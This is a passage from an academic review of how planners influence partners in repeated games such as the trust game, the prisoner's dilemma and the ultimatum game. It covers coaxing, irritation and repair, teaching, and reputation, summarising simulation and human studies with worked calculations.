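| Present stance | Investment | Next: trusting | Next: neutral | Next: hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Trusting | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Neutral | 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
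| Hostile | 5 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Hostile | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

Investments between 0 and 5 give probabilities in between, in proportion to the amount. Because the immediate gain or loss is also proportional to the amount, a partial investment never has a higher expected payoff than the better of investing all 5 or nothing. The planner also doesn't need to invest to test the partner, because it sees whether the partner cooperates even when it invests nothing.

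Unlike in the two-stance model, a planner that invests nothing gets 10 points whether or not the partner cooperates. Goodwill is therefore valuable only if the planner later invests, and trying to win back a hostile partner is worthwhile only if those investments earn back the points lost in the attempt.

The results below are calculated from these probabilities and do not appear in Shah and Pashea's paper. They assume that the planner knows the partner's type and current stance, that the type never changes, and that the planner makes the best choice in every later round.

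With a hostile cooperator, full investment loses 0.875 points now but gains more than that later if γ is above about 0.87. At γ = 0.9 the later gain is 0.95, so the margin is small. With a hostile reciprocator, full investment loses 2.75 points now, and the later gain is only 0.71 at γ = 0.9. That gain rises no higher than 1.29 even as γ approaches 1, so no amount of patience makes the investment worthwhile.

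Hostility in this game wears off by itself. In each round, a hostile partner has a 20% chance of ending its hostility if the planner invests nothing and a 40% chance if the planner invests in full. Investing in every round therefore shortens the average spell of hostility from 5 rounds to 2.5. With a reciprocator, the planner gives up 2.75 points a round over those 2.5 rounds, or about 6.9 points. In the long run, a patient planner that follows the best policy with a reciprocator earns about 1.2 points a round more than it would by never investing. Ending hostility 2.5 rounds sooner therefore gains it only about 3 points, which is less than it gave up. With a cooperator, the same calculation gives a loss of 2.2 points and a gain of about 4, so investing is worthwhile.

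The best policy towards a hostile reciprocator is to keep the points, watch for the hostility to pass, and then invest in full again. The planner gains much more by preventing hostility than by ending it. At γ = 0.9, full investment in a reciprocator raises the planner's later payoff by 4.02 if the partner is trusting and by 2.38 if it is neutral. In both cases it also brings a gain in the current round. With an exploiter, investing is worthwhile only while the partner is trusting, and with a random partner it never is.

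These results apply to the partner that cooperated for eight rounds and then defected twice. If the planner is sure that this partner is a reciprocator, full investment gains a total of 2.63 when the partner is still neutral and loses 2.04 when it has become hostile (again at γ = 0.9). A planner that will know the partner's stance from the next round on should invest if it puts the probability of "neutral" above 44%. The decision depends on this belief because being generous to a neutral partner sacrifices less payoff, and a neutral partner is easier to influence.

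A planner that looks only a few rounds ahead can miss the benefit. Shah and Pashea's planner considers sequences of four investments, including the current one. A planner that added up points over four rounds, without discounting, would calculate a later gain of 0.66 from investing in a hostile cooperator. That is less than the immediate loss, so it would hold back. It would have to count six rounds for the gain to outweigh the loss. Shah and Pashea's planner uses active inference and doesn't choose in quite this way.

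### What the simulated planner earned

Shah and Pashea focused more on a planner's confidence in its predictions than on what it gives up to influence a partner. Their planner keeps a separate measure of how well it has been predicting each partner, and acts more decisively when that measure is high. The measure is as high for a partner that reliably defects as for one that reliably cooperates. In the simulations, it was closely related to how surprising a partner's responses were (a partial correlation of −0.66) and almost unrelated to how much the planner earned from that partner (0.09).

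The planner earned 2,003 points on average in 200-round games where it could choose among four partners. A version that tracked its confidence without acting on it earned 1,967, but the 95% interval for the difference (−9 to 84) includes zero. A planner that never invested would have earned exactly 2,000, so over a whole game the gains from investing barely exceeded the losses. The planner also chose the exploiter in 24% of rounds and the cooperator in only 30%, although investing in an exploiter rarely yields a net gain.

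Shah and Pashea then paired the planner with an exploiter that began in a trusting stance and became hostile at round 31 of 120. The confidence the planner had built up in the first 30 rounds kept influencing its choices after the betrayal, because the measure changes only gradually and the planner cannot infer that the measure is out of date. This lag doesn't seem to have lowered its payoff much, since over the whole game it earned 58 points more than a planner with no measure of confidence. Making confidence respond more strongly to each surprise produced larger swings but did not steadily raise the payoff.

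In a further set of simulations, a trusting cooperator became a hostile exploiter at round 81 and changed back at round 121. Different versions of the planner chose this partner in 53% to 68% of the remaining rounds, and in the last 50 rounds they earned between 99% and 106% of their earnings before the betrayal. The version without a measure of confidence was well within both ranges. The experimenters scheduled the partner's return to cooperation, so these runs test how well a planner takes advantage of a repaired relationship, not whether its generosity can repair one. A comparison with a planner that ignored its own effect on the partner's stance would have shown how much planned influence was worth, but none of the simulations included such a planner.

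### Looking further ahead helps only if the partner reciprocates

In the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, suppose that the partner plays tit-for-tat, copying the planner's previous move, and is about to cooperate. If the planner cooperates too, it gets 3 points instead of 5, a loss of 2. The partner will then cooperate in the next round instead of defecting, which gains the planner 4 points if it defects in that round (5 instead of 1). The planner has to consider both rounds to find that the gain exceeds the loss. If the partner's behaviour doesn't depend on the planner's, cooperating brings no later gain, however far ahead the planner looks.

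*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) simulates a planner that gives some weight to its partner's payoff and the rest to its own, and learns to predict the partner from the history of play. With a weight of 0.3 on the partner's payoff, the planner cooperated with a tit-for-tat partner in 47% of rounds when it considered only the current round, and in 95% when it also considered the next one. Its own payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93 per round. The planner predicted that the tit-for-tat partner was about 99 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the planner had cooperated than after it had defected. For the other fixed strategies tested, this difference was at most 8 points, and looking further ahead changed the planner's behaviour little.

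The result was different when the partner was the same kind of agent as the planner and put the same weight on the other's payoff, but considered only the current round. The table shows the share of rounds in which both cooperated.

| Weight on the partner's payoff | Planner considers 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
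| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.141 |
| 0.4 | 0.529 | 0.478 | 0.461 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Looking ahead *reduced* cooperation slightly at the middle weights and made almost no difference at the others. These partners hardly responded to what the planner did in the previous round, so cooperating now brought little cooperation later. Planning over more rounds therefore increased the temptation to defect without adding a reward for cooperating.

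Albarracin and colleagues repeated the comparison with three sets of payoffs, using a simpler planner that does not learn about its partner. Each entry below gives the share of mutual cooperation when the planner considers one round and when it considers four. The payoffs are listed in the order joint cooperation, cooperating alone, defecting alone and joint defection.

| Payoffs | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
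|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (3, 0, 5, 1) | 0.78 → 0.56 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.92 |
| Weak temptation (3, 1, 4, 2) | 0.17 → 0.20 | 0.78 → 0.56 | 0.98 → 0.76 |
| High temptation (5, 0, 8, 1) | 0.99 → 0.81 | 1.00 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.99 |

Cooperation is most common where the temptation to defect is greatest, because a planner that cares about its partner's payoff also counts the 8 points the partner gets by exploiting it. This cooperation is generosity and does not depend on any expected return. Planning further ahead reduced this cooperation in every case but one, where there was little to begin with. When Albarracin and colleagues let the agents learn about each other, the reduction remained at a weight of 0.3 under the standard and high-temptation payoffs and disappeared at the two higher weights. Its size therefore depends considerably on how the planner models its partner.

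They also point out that, in such comparisons, a change in behaviour that looks like the effect of foresight may only be noise. Some planning programs divide a plan's total value by the number of rounds it covers. These programs choose plans at random, with better plans more likely, so dividing the values makes their choices noisier.

In another comparison, agents that learned to predict each other but gave no weight to each other's payoff never achieved mutual cooperation, while agents with a weight of 0.6 did so in 95% of rounds. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that prediction does not produce cooperation unless the agent also values its partner's welfare. However, all the agents in that comparison considered only the current round, so later returns could not affect their decisions. By the tit-for-tat calculation above, an entirely selfish planner that looked two rounds ahead would cooperate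 with a reciprocating partner. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that patient self-interest may produce some of the cooperation that concern for the partner produces in their model.

Concern for the partner's payoff can also lead an agent to cooperate when it never gains from it. An agent that gave its partner's payoff a weight of 0.6 cooperated in at least 97% of rounds against every fixed strategy it played. Against a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated, earning nothing while the partner earned 5 points a round.

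Some evidence points to a similar pattern in language models. *SODE* (2026) added a reminder of the long horizon to the agents' instructions in a repeated game, without changing the payoffs or the rules. Cooperation with a generous partner stayed higher across the rounds with the reminder than without it. Cooperation with an extortionate partner collapsed quickly in both cases. A planner that weighs later returns would behave this way, but the reminder may simply have worked as a hint to cooperate, which the models stopped following once the partner began to exploit them.

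## Coaxing and repair in the trust game

To find out what people do in practice, psychologists have had hundreds of pairs play the ten-round trust game, in which the first mover is called the investor and the second the trustee. If the investor sends a of its 20 units and the trustee returns y of the tripled amount, the investor ends the round with 20 − a + y and the trustee with 3a − y. The investor breaks even when the trustee returns a third of what it received.

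A trustee who wants larger investments later can return more than a fair share now, which is known as coaxing. A trustee who cares about fairness may return just as much, so researchers have tried to distinguish the two motives by fitting models of planning to people's choices and by varying whether an action can affect later rounds.

### Guilt, levels of reasoning and horizons

In their Monte Carlo study, Hula and colleagues describe each player by its guilt, its level of reasoning and its planning horizon. A player's utility is its payoff minus its guilt times its lead over the other player. Guilt can be 0 ("greedy"), 0.4 ("pragmatic") or 1 ("guilty"). After a full investment, each unit that the trustee returns lowers its payoff by 1 and its lead by 2, so a trustee with guilt g gains 2g − 1 in utility per unit until the two players are level. This is positive only if g is above 0.5, so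 a pragmatic trustee that considers only the current round keeps everything, as a greedy one does. But returning a unit lowers the pragmatic trustee's utility by only 0.2, compared with 1 for the greedy trustee, so the pragmatic trustee needs much less later investment to make coaxing worthwhile.

Guilt gives a trustee no reason to return anything after a small investment. If the investor sends 5 units, both players have 15 before any repayment, so the trustee has no advantage to feel guilty about. In this model, a trustee who responds generously to a small investment is either planning ahead or choosing partly at random.

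At the lowest level of reasoning, level 0, a player assumes the other player infers nothing about it. A level 1 trustee assumes it faces a level 0 investor, and a level 2 investor assumes it faces a level 1 trustee. Because planning is useless to a level 0 trustee, a level 1 investor behaves like a level 0 investor and a level 2 trustee like a level 1 trustee. The simulations therefore use levels 0 and 2 for investors and levels 0 and 1 for trustees.

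Players plan 0, 2 or 7 rounds ahead. A planning horizon of 7 represents any horizon from 4 to 9, since these all lead to much the same play. Players learn only about each other's guilt, and each assumes the other has the same planning horizon.

They also learn slowly. A player starts with a tally of 1 for each of the three guilt levels. After each move by the other player, it adds to each tally the probability of that move under that guilt level, and its belief in a level is that tally's share of the total. Suppose a guilty trustee would make a certain return with probability 0.6, a pragmatic one with probability 0.3 and a greedy one with probability 0.1 (invented figures). The tallies become 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1, and the investor's belief that the trustee is guilty rises from 0.33 to 0.40. Bayes' rule would have raised it to 0.60. The investor is therefore slow to start trusting the trustee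 and slow to stop. Hula and colleagues took this approximation to Bayes' rule from earlier work on the game.

### How the search chooses an action

A round can turn out in 21 ways if investments come in steps of 5 and the trustee has five possible returns to each (and none to make after an investment of zero). A player with a horizon of 7 would have to consider about 38 billion sequences of moves. Hula and colleagues instead sample some of them, using a method called partially observable Monte Carlo planning, or POMCP. For an investor about to choose, one run of the program goes as follows:

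1. The program draws a guilt level for the trustee from the investor's current belief, and treats it as true for the rest of the run.
2. It chooses an investment. Investments that did well in earlier runs are more likely, but the program adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried.
3. It simulates the trustee's response. If the trustee is at level 1, the program also has to keep track of what the trustee believes about the investor.
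4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for later rounds until it reaches a sequence of moves that no earlier run has reached. It adds this sequence to its records and plays out the remaining rounds up to the horizon with a crude rule that considers only immediate payoffs.
5. It adds up the investor's payoffs and uses the total to update the average value of each choice made on the way.

If N runs have passed through a situation and n of them took a particular action there, the bonus for that action is 25 × √(ln N / n). It shrinks as the program tries the action more often. After a run with total payoff R, the program updates the action's average value Q by

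Q ← Q + (R − Q)/n

where n now includes the latest run. After many runs, the investor chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/3), so an action worth 3 points more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. With 25,000 runs, the probabilities for the first move were within about 0.1 of those from a million runs, even for a player looking nine rounds ahead.

### Coaxing to cooperate and coaxing to exploit

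Hula and colleagues simulated 60 games for each pairing of players. When a guilty level 2 investor played a guilty level 1 trustee, investments rose sooner and the two players earned significantly more if both planned seven rounds ahead rather than two. A guilty level 1 trustee could also use high early returns to draw a pragmatic investor into cooperation.

A pragmatic level 1 trustee with a horizon of 7 also began with high returns, but later kept more for itself. A guilty level 0 investor believed until near the end that the trustee was guilty too. A level 2 investor remained unsure whether the trustee was guilty and cut its investments soon after the returns fell. With a horizon of 2, the trustee started to exploit the investor too soon and built up much less trust. In the early rounds, an investor has little evidence to distinguish a trustee that wants lasting cooperation from a patient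 one that will exploit the investor later.

Deeper reasoning didn't protect an investor that planned less far ahead. A level 2 investor with a horizon of 2 should have been able to see through a level 1 trustee, but a pragmatic trustee with a horizon of 7 exploited it for almost the whole game. This is probably largely because the investor assumes that the trustee has the same horizon. A pragmatic trustee that looked only two rounds ahead would soon have started keeping the money, so when this one keeps returning it, the investor mistakes its long-term planning for guilt. An investor that could also learn the trustee's horizon might be harder to deceive, but Hula and colleagues note that the computation would be far more difficult.

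Coaxing failed with greedy level 0 investors. It convinced them that the trustee was guilty, but they continued to invest very little.

### What a fitted horizon measures

Hula and colleagues fitted the model to 195 pairs by finding the guilt, level and horizon that made each person's ten choices most probable. With these settings, the model gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 31% (calculated from the reported fit), compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. The model explains some of how people play, but leaves much of it unexplained.

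A fitted horizon may also not reflect how far ahead a person plans. When Hula and colleagues fitted the model to games it had generated, they often classed far-sighted investors as short-sighted if the trustee was short-sighted. Looking further ahead gains an investor nothing against such a trustee, so both kinds of investor play alike. In the human data, healthy investors had shorter fitted horizons when they faced trustees with borderline personality disorder, a psychiatric condition marked by unstable relationships and difficulty with trust. The investors may have planned less far ahead with these partners, or they may have planned just as far ahead without this changing their choices.

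### Irritation and repair

Real investors sometimes withdraw much more suddenly than this model predicts. In one pair, the trustee returned little in rounds 3 and 6, and both times the investor sent nothing in the next round. In simulated runs of those two rounds, the model's investor sent nothing only 11% and 13.5% of the time. In their study of risk and irritation, Hula and colleagues added both to the model. The investor's attitude to risk determines how it values a unit it keeps compared with a unit it gets back.

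Each player has an irritation weight v, which starts at 0, and a fixed irritability ζ of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the other player's move is worse than the player expected, v rises by ζ, and if it is better, v falls by ζ. It never goes below 0 or above 1. The player then chooses an action with probability

(1 − v) × (probability when calm) + v × (probability when irritated)

An irritated player doesn't plan, feels no guilt and ignores everything it has learned about its partner. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investor has a 5% chance of sending nothing when calm and an 85% chance when irritated. If ζ is 0.5, one disappointing return raises a calm investor's chance of sending nothing to 45%. A second disappointing return would then raise it to 85%, whereas a generous one would bring it back to 5%.

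A trustee that considers that the investor might be irritable can plan to repair cooperation. In one simulated game, Hula and colleagues forced the trustee to make a poor return in round 2 to an investor with ζ = 0.5. The investor retaliated in round 3, and the trustee's estimate of the probability that the investor was irritable rose from 0.50 to 0.58. The trustee therefore returned more than the investor expected in round 4, and cooperation recovered and lasted until close to the end. When the trustee didn't consider irritability, it missed the chance to make amends. The investor's irritation weight reached 1, investments stayed low and both players earned little.

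Awareness of irritability lowers a trustee's earnings if the investor isn't irritable. Trustees that ignored irritability drew almost equally high investments from calm investors while returning less. The benefit of planning for repair therefore depends on how likely the partner is to hold a grudge.

### Seven parameters for ten choices

Hula and colleagues fitted the extended model to 93 pairs from *The Rupture and Repair of Cooperation in Borderline Personality Disorder* (King-Casas, Sharp and colleagues, 2008). All the investors were healthy, while 55 of the trustees had borderline personality disorder and 38 were healthy controls. The model assigned a typical probability of 44% to the investors' actual choices and 47% to the trustees'. In the pair with the two sudden withdrawals, the simulated investor sent nothing in half the runs of the extended model, compared with 23% when the model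 included risk but not irritation.

The obvious worry is that the model uses seven parameters to explain ten choices per person. Hula and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare models using a score that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Investors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk or irritation | 27.3 | 24.0 |
| With risk | 21.7 | 21.3 |
| With risk and irritation | 20.1 | 18.2 |

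For investors, most of the improvement came from risk. The case for irritation also depends on how the score penalises extra parameters. The score uses a small-sample correction that reduces the penalty to about 0.46 per parameter, whereas the more usual penalty, the natural logarithm of the number of choices, would be 2.3. Irritation adds two parameters, a player's own irritability and its initial belief about the other player's, so the usual penalty would be 4.6 per person. Calculated from the reported figures, the gain in fit before any penalty is only about 2.5 for investors and 4.0 for trustees, so the usual penalty would favour leaving irritation out. The model's ability to reproduce sudden breakdowns is a better argument for including it, although the published example is a single selected pair.

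Hula and colleagues call trustees "perilous" if they have no guilt, are unaware that investors may be irritable, or both. Of the trustees with borderline personality disorder, 60% were perilous, compared with 29% of the controls (p = 0.0034). Once Hula and colleagues separated perilous trustees from the rest, average investments and returns no longer differed between patients and controls. This suggests that the diagnosis matters less than a way of playing that some healthy people share. But they derived the label from the same choices it is supposed to explain, and they based it on the two features on which the groups had already been found to differ. The label would be more convincing if it predicted how a trustee played in a new game.

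### Does coaxing work on real investors?

King-Casas and colleagues found that investments held up over ten rounds with healthy trustees but fell in the second half of the game with trustees who had borderline personality disorder. They then looked at rounds in which the investor sent 5 units or fewer, and counted a return of at least a third of the tripled amount as coaxing. Investors sent more for up to four rounds after coaxing than after smaller returns. Healthy trustees coaxed almost twice as often as patients.

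This measure of coaxing is lenient, because a return of one third only gives investors their money back. The comparison also doesn't show that a single return had a lasting effect. A trustee that returns money after a low investment will probably do so again in the next few rounds, and the investor may be responding to those later returns.

King-Casas and colleagues had another 68 healthy investors play with a computer that imitated either the patients or the healthy trustees. Cooperation broke down when the computer played like the patients. Because the experimenters controlled the trustee's behaviour, this is better evidence that how a trustee plays affects what investors do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coaxing from other differences in how the two groups played. In *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, the rate at which trustees reciprocated was the most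 important factor in how investments changed.

Patients may have less difficulty as investors. *The paradoxical decline and growth of trust* describes an earlier experiment in which the trustee cooperated for five rounds, kept the whole investment, then cooperated again. Patients and healthy investors sent similar amounts on average during the betrayal and the repair, though patients may have sent less during the first five rounds.

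### A prompt not to retaliate

*(Re)building Cooperation* (Guennouni, Dupret and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can be persuaded to coax. In this randomised trial, 318 people played two 15-round trust games as trustees. The investor was a program with a hidden state of low, medium or high trust. The researchers used data from human games to estimate how much it invested in each state and how the trustee's returns changed its state. Late in each game, the program sent only 2 units, whatever its state. Between the games, half the participants considered how they would respond to a low investment and then read that punishing the investor could reduce its trust further, while kindness might win it back. The other half solved anagrams.

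In the second game, participants who had read the advice returned 47.4% of what they received, compared with 41.4% in the control group. The gap was widest, at 13 percentage points, in the round with the low investment. The share of participants who retaliated, meaning they returned less than 30% on average from that round on, rose from 21% to 37% in the control group but changed little among those who had read the advice (17% and 20%).

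After such a low investment, the trustee has only 6 units to divide, so returning an extra 13 percentage points costs less than one unit. Coaxing costs more over a whole game. A trustee who returns 47.4% instead of 41.4% keeps about 10% less of each investment, and investments have to be about 11% higher to make up for it. The program did send more to participants who had read the advice, because it responded to their higher returns. But the researchers had set it to ignore the response to the forced low investment, so generosity in that round could not change what it sent later. That round therefore shows how people try to repair a relationship, but not whether the attempt works.

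Guennouni and colleagues accept that participants may simply have followed the advice. The effect did not carry over to a seven-round prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner, where the same reasoning about retaliation would have been useful. But participants who said after reading the advice that they would cooperate more tended to raise their returns around the low investment. About a third said so, which suggests that the rest were not persuaded or already played that way.

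### Rejecting an offer to get a better one

While the trial changed what people knew about influence, *Humans use forward thinking to exploit social controllability* (Na, Chung and colleagues, 2021) changed whether they could have any. Participants played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $20 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Each participant responded to offers from two teams, with a new team member making the offer in each round. With one team, rejecting an offer raised the next one, and accepting it lowered the next one, by $0, $1 or $2 with equal probability. With the other team, offers were random. Nobody told the participants that the teams differed or that a computer made all the offers.

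Rejecting a $5 offer here gives up money now to get higher offers from the team later. If the offer changes by the average of $1 each round, falling after an acceptance and rising after a rejection, a responder who accepts every offer gets 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = $14 over four rounds, while one who rejects only the first gets 0 + 6 + 5 + 4 = $15. A responder who cares only about money therefore has to look at least three rounds ahead for the rejection to pay.

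Among 48 participants in the laboratory, offers averaged $5.90 when rejection had an effect and $4.80 when it did not. This alone is weak evidence of planning, since anyone who rejects low offers out of annoyance will also push the offers up. The rejection rates are more telling:

| Offer | Laboratory, influence possible | Laboratory, no influence | Online, influence possible | Online, no influence |
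|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4–6 | 66% | 45% | 67% | 59% |
| $7–9 | 28% | 8% | 47% | 15% |

The online figures come from a replication with 1,342 people. In both samples, people turned down decent offers more often when doing so could lead to better ones. Part of the difference may arise because people who have seen high offers come to expect them.

Na and colleagues allowed for this by including in their models a changing idea of what counts as a normal offer. Models in which people looked ahead still fitted better than one in which they considered only the current offer, though looking more than two rounds ahead added little. But the forward-looking models also fitted better for the team whose offers were random, where planning was useless. Participants rated their control over that team at 44 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for the other team, so they may have planned because they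 wrongly believed they had influence. Alternatively, the models may pick up something other than planning.

The results were similar when Na and colleagues told 27 other participants that they were playing with a computer. People may plan the same way with anything that responds to them, whether or not they think of it as a person.

### Teaching a partner at one's own expense

To measure what a planner gives up to influence its partner, an observer must know what the planner expected the partner to do. Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence*, asked players for these expectations. In their main experiment, 64 students played two games in fixed pairs, 20 rounds each, with a new partner for the second game. In every round they chose one of three actions and stated how likely they thought each of their partner's actions was. They earned money for accurate predictions as well as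 from the game. Each game had one equilibrium in which both players chose an action without randomizing, meaning neither could do better by changing only their own action.

A player who only predicts should choose the action that pays best given the stated belief. Hyndman and colleagues looked for players who repeatedly chose their equilibrium action although it paid less, apparently to get the partner to follow. They call this teaching. In the first ten rounds, when players departed from the action that paid best, they chose the equilibrium action 62% of the time in one game and 46% in the other, compared with the 33% that random choice would give. Both figures fell in the last ten rounds, as expected if teaching is an investment, because less time remained to benefit from it.

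Of the 32 pairs, 17 settled on the equilibrium in one game and 16 in the other. The player who settled first typically began choosing the equilibrium action for good three or four rounds before it became the best choice given that player's stated beliefs. The player who settled second began choosing it for good at almost the same time as it became the best choice given their stated beliefs. This is what one would expect if one player led and the other followed, although people's stated beliefs may not always match their real ones.

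Teaching often failed. In one pair, a player chose the equilibrium action for ten rounds in a row, although it was the best choice given her stated beliefs in only two, and then mostly gave up. Her partner had tried the matching action three times without sticking to it, and would have earned 37% more by keeping to it from the fourth round. Among pairs that never settled, Hyndman and colleagues counted 22 teaching attempts of at least three rounds, 16 of which began when the action was not the best choice. These attempts lasted 5.6 rounds on average, whereas in successful pairs where one player settled first, the other followed after an average of 3.2 rounds. Players in failed pairs were at least as good as those in successful pairs at choosing the best action for their beliefs, so they seem to have failed because their beliefs changed too slowly.

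Hyndman and colleagues also made teaching harder. In one version, players met a new partner in every round. In another, they saw only their own payoffs, so they could not work out what to teach. Fewer pairs settled on the equilibrium, and those that did took longer. Standard models in which players only learn from the past predict no such change. When they instead gave each player a fourth action, 4 of 10 pairs settled in each game, but there were too few pairs to show a reliable difference from the original games.

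## Reputation: changing what the partner believes about the planner

The players who accepted lower payoffs to teach their partners were trying to change what those partners expected of them. Theories of reputation model this kind of influence by assuming that the partner does not know the planner's type and revises its belief about it after each of the planner's actions. That belief is the planner's reputation. The planner cannot observe it directly, but can infer it if it knows what the partner believed at the start and what the partner has seen since.

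Most of these theories assume that the planner may be a commitment type, which always follows one fixed strategy. An ordinary planner does whatever gives it the highest total payoff. Suppose the partner puts probability μ on a commitment type that always cooperates, and expects an ordinary planner to cooperate in this round with probability s. If the planner cooperates, Bayes' rule gives

μ′ = μ / (μ + (1 − μ)s)

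With μ = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the planner's reputation rises to 0.36. With s = 1, it stays at 0.1, because the partner expected cooperation from either type. So conduct improves a reputation only if an ordinary planner might well have behaved differently, usually because the conduct requires a sacrifice. A single defection reduces μ to zero.

### A small chance of tit-for-tat

In a prisoner's dilemma of known length, backward induction leads both players to defect throughout. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that a little doubt about the other player can overturn this result. In the paper's main model, the partner thinks there is a small probability μ that the planner can only play tit-for-tat, and that the planner is otherwise ordinary. Both players add up their payoffs without discounting.

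If an ordinary planner ever departs from tit-for-tat, both players know from then on that it is ordinary, and they defect in all the remaining rounds. The planner therefore has to retaliate after a defection as well as cooperate after cooperation. Forgiving the partner could restore cooperation in the trust game, but here it would reveal that the planner is ordinary.

The partner can cooperate until the planner first defects, and defect from then on. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects), compared with joint defection, the partner gains 2 points a round if the planner plays tit-for-tat and loses at most 1 point in total if the planner is ordinary. If μ is the probability that the planner plays tit-for-tat and n rounds are left, the expected gain is at least 2μn − 1. Even if μ is 1%, cooperation is worth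 trying when more than 50 rounds remain.

An ordinary planner that imitates tit-for-tat finishes within 5 points of its partner's total, so it also gains from a long run of cooperation. Defecting would bring it a few extra points immediately but lose the gains from later cooperation. With these payoffs, the formula of Kreps and colleagues implies that the planner plays tit-for-tat whenever more than 6/μ + 2 rounds remain. This threshold is 62 rounds if μ is 10% and 602 if μ is 1%, regardless of the game's length. In a game of 1,000 rounds with μ at 10%, an ordinary planner therefore imitates tit-for-tat for at least the first 938. In some equilibria the partner still defects occasionally in the early rounds, but the number of such rounds also has a limit that doesn't depend on the game's length.

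These limits are loose. In an example with slightly different payoffs and a partner that is certain it faces tit-for-tat, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although defection should occur only in the last one.

A short example shows why imitation benefits the planner. Suppose three rounds remain and the partner is about to cooperate. The partner will defect in the last round whatever it believes, so an ordinary planner has no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round, but it does have a reason to cooperate now. If the planner defects now, it gets 5 points and then 1 in each of the other rounds, for a total of 7. If it cooperates now, it gets 3, then 5 by defecting against a partner that still cooperates, then 1, for a total of 9.

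This assumes that the partner will cooperate in the second of the three rounds, even though it knows that an ordinary planner will defect there. If the partner cooperates in that round and defects in the last, it gets 3 + 5 against tit-for-tat and 0 + 1 against an ordinary planner. If it defects in both, it gets 5 + 1 and 1 + 1. Cooperating is better if

8μ + (1 − μ) > 6μ + 2(1 − μ)

which holds if μ is above one-third. For the partner to cooperate in the first of the three rounds as well, μ has to be at least two-thirds, because the partner could otherwise defect at once and then win tit-for-tat back. In longer games a much smaller μ is enough.

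In the first of these rounds, the partner knows that an ordinary planner would cooperate too, so μ doesn't change when the planner cooperates. The planner gives up 2 points only to keep its reputation from falling to zero.

The partner may not need to doubt that the planner is ordinary. Suppose the partner knows this, but the planner isn't sure that it knows. Kreps and colleagues argue that the planner will still imitate tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping the partner believes it is a real tit-for-tat player. The partner will act as if it believes this, because it also gains from the cooperation.

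However, the outcome depends heavily on which type the partner thinks the planner might be. The doubt may concern payoffs, in that a player might prefer joint cooperation to exploiting the other. In that case, Kreps and colleagues show that both players defect throughout if only one player's payoffs are in doubt. If both players' payoffs are in doubt, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9* of a game theory course at MIT, describes a more general result, which is that with a suitable choice of commitment type, a long enough game can support almost any outcome that both players prefer to the single-round equilibrium.

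The same reasoning can support aggression. In the "chain-store" game, an established firm faces a series of possible rivals, who think it might be a type that always fights. Even a firm that isn't this type would fight an early rival at a loss to protect that reputation, so rivals stay out until the last few rounds.

### The price of a reputation

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, reduced this dependence on the assumed type by finding a lower bound on a patient planner's payoff that holds in every equilibrium, rather than describing equilibrium play. The planner plays indefinitely and faces a new partner in each round. Each partner cares only about their own round but knows what happened in all the earlier ones.

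Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, illustrates the result with a firm that chooses between high and low effort and customers who choose between an expensive and a cheap product. Treating high effort as cooperation and the expensive purchase as trust, the payoffs are as follows, with the planner's first:

| | Partner trusts | Partner does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Planner cooperates | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
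| Planner defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The planner and its partner choose at the same time. A partner that expects cooperation with probability p gets 3p points on average by trusting and 1 + p by not trusting, so it trusts if p is at least one half. Defecting always earns the planner 1 point more in the current round than cooperating. If partners knew that the planner was ordinary, a reasonably patient planner (γ of at least 0.5) could average anywhere from 1 point a round, if partners never trusted it, to 2 points, if they always did.

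Suppose that partners initially put a probability of 1% on the planner being a commitment type that always cooperates, and that the planner cooperates in every round. A partner who doesn't trust the planner expects cooperation with a probability of at most one half. When the planner then cooperates, Bayes' rule divides the planner's reputation by this probability, so the reputation at least doubles. In rounds where the partner trusts the planner, the reputation stays the same or rises. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) uses the same doubling argument.

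Successive surprises therefore raise the reputation from 1% to at least 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. Once the reputation reaches 64%, the partner expects cooperation with a probability of at least 64%, so it trusts the planner. There can be at most six surprises, whether they come at the start or hundreds of rounds apart.

If partners trust only when they expect cooperation with probability at least p*, the number of surprises is at most log μ / log p*. The table gives this bound rounded down to a whole number.

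| Initial reputation | p* = 0.5 | p* = 0.75 | p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 8 | 21 |
| 1% | 6 | 16 | 43 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 24 | 65 |

Making the commitment type ten times less likely adds only three surprises when p* is 0.5. Partners that require a high probability of cooperation before they trust are a bigger obstacle, because their beliefs change little when they see cooperation they already thought fairly likely.

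The worst case for the planner is that all six surprises come first. It then gets 0 in each of those rounds and at least 2 in every later round. The discounted average per round is therefore at least

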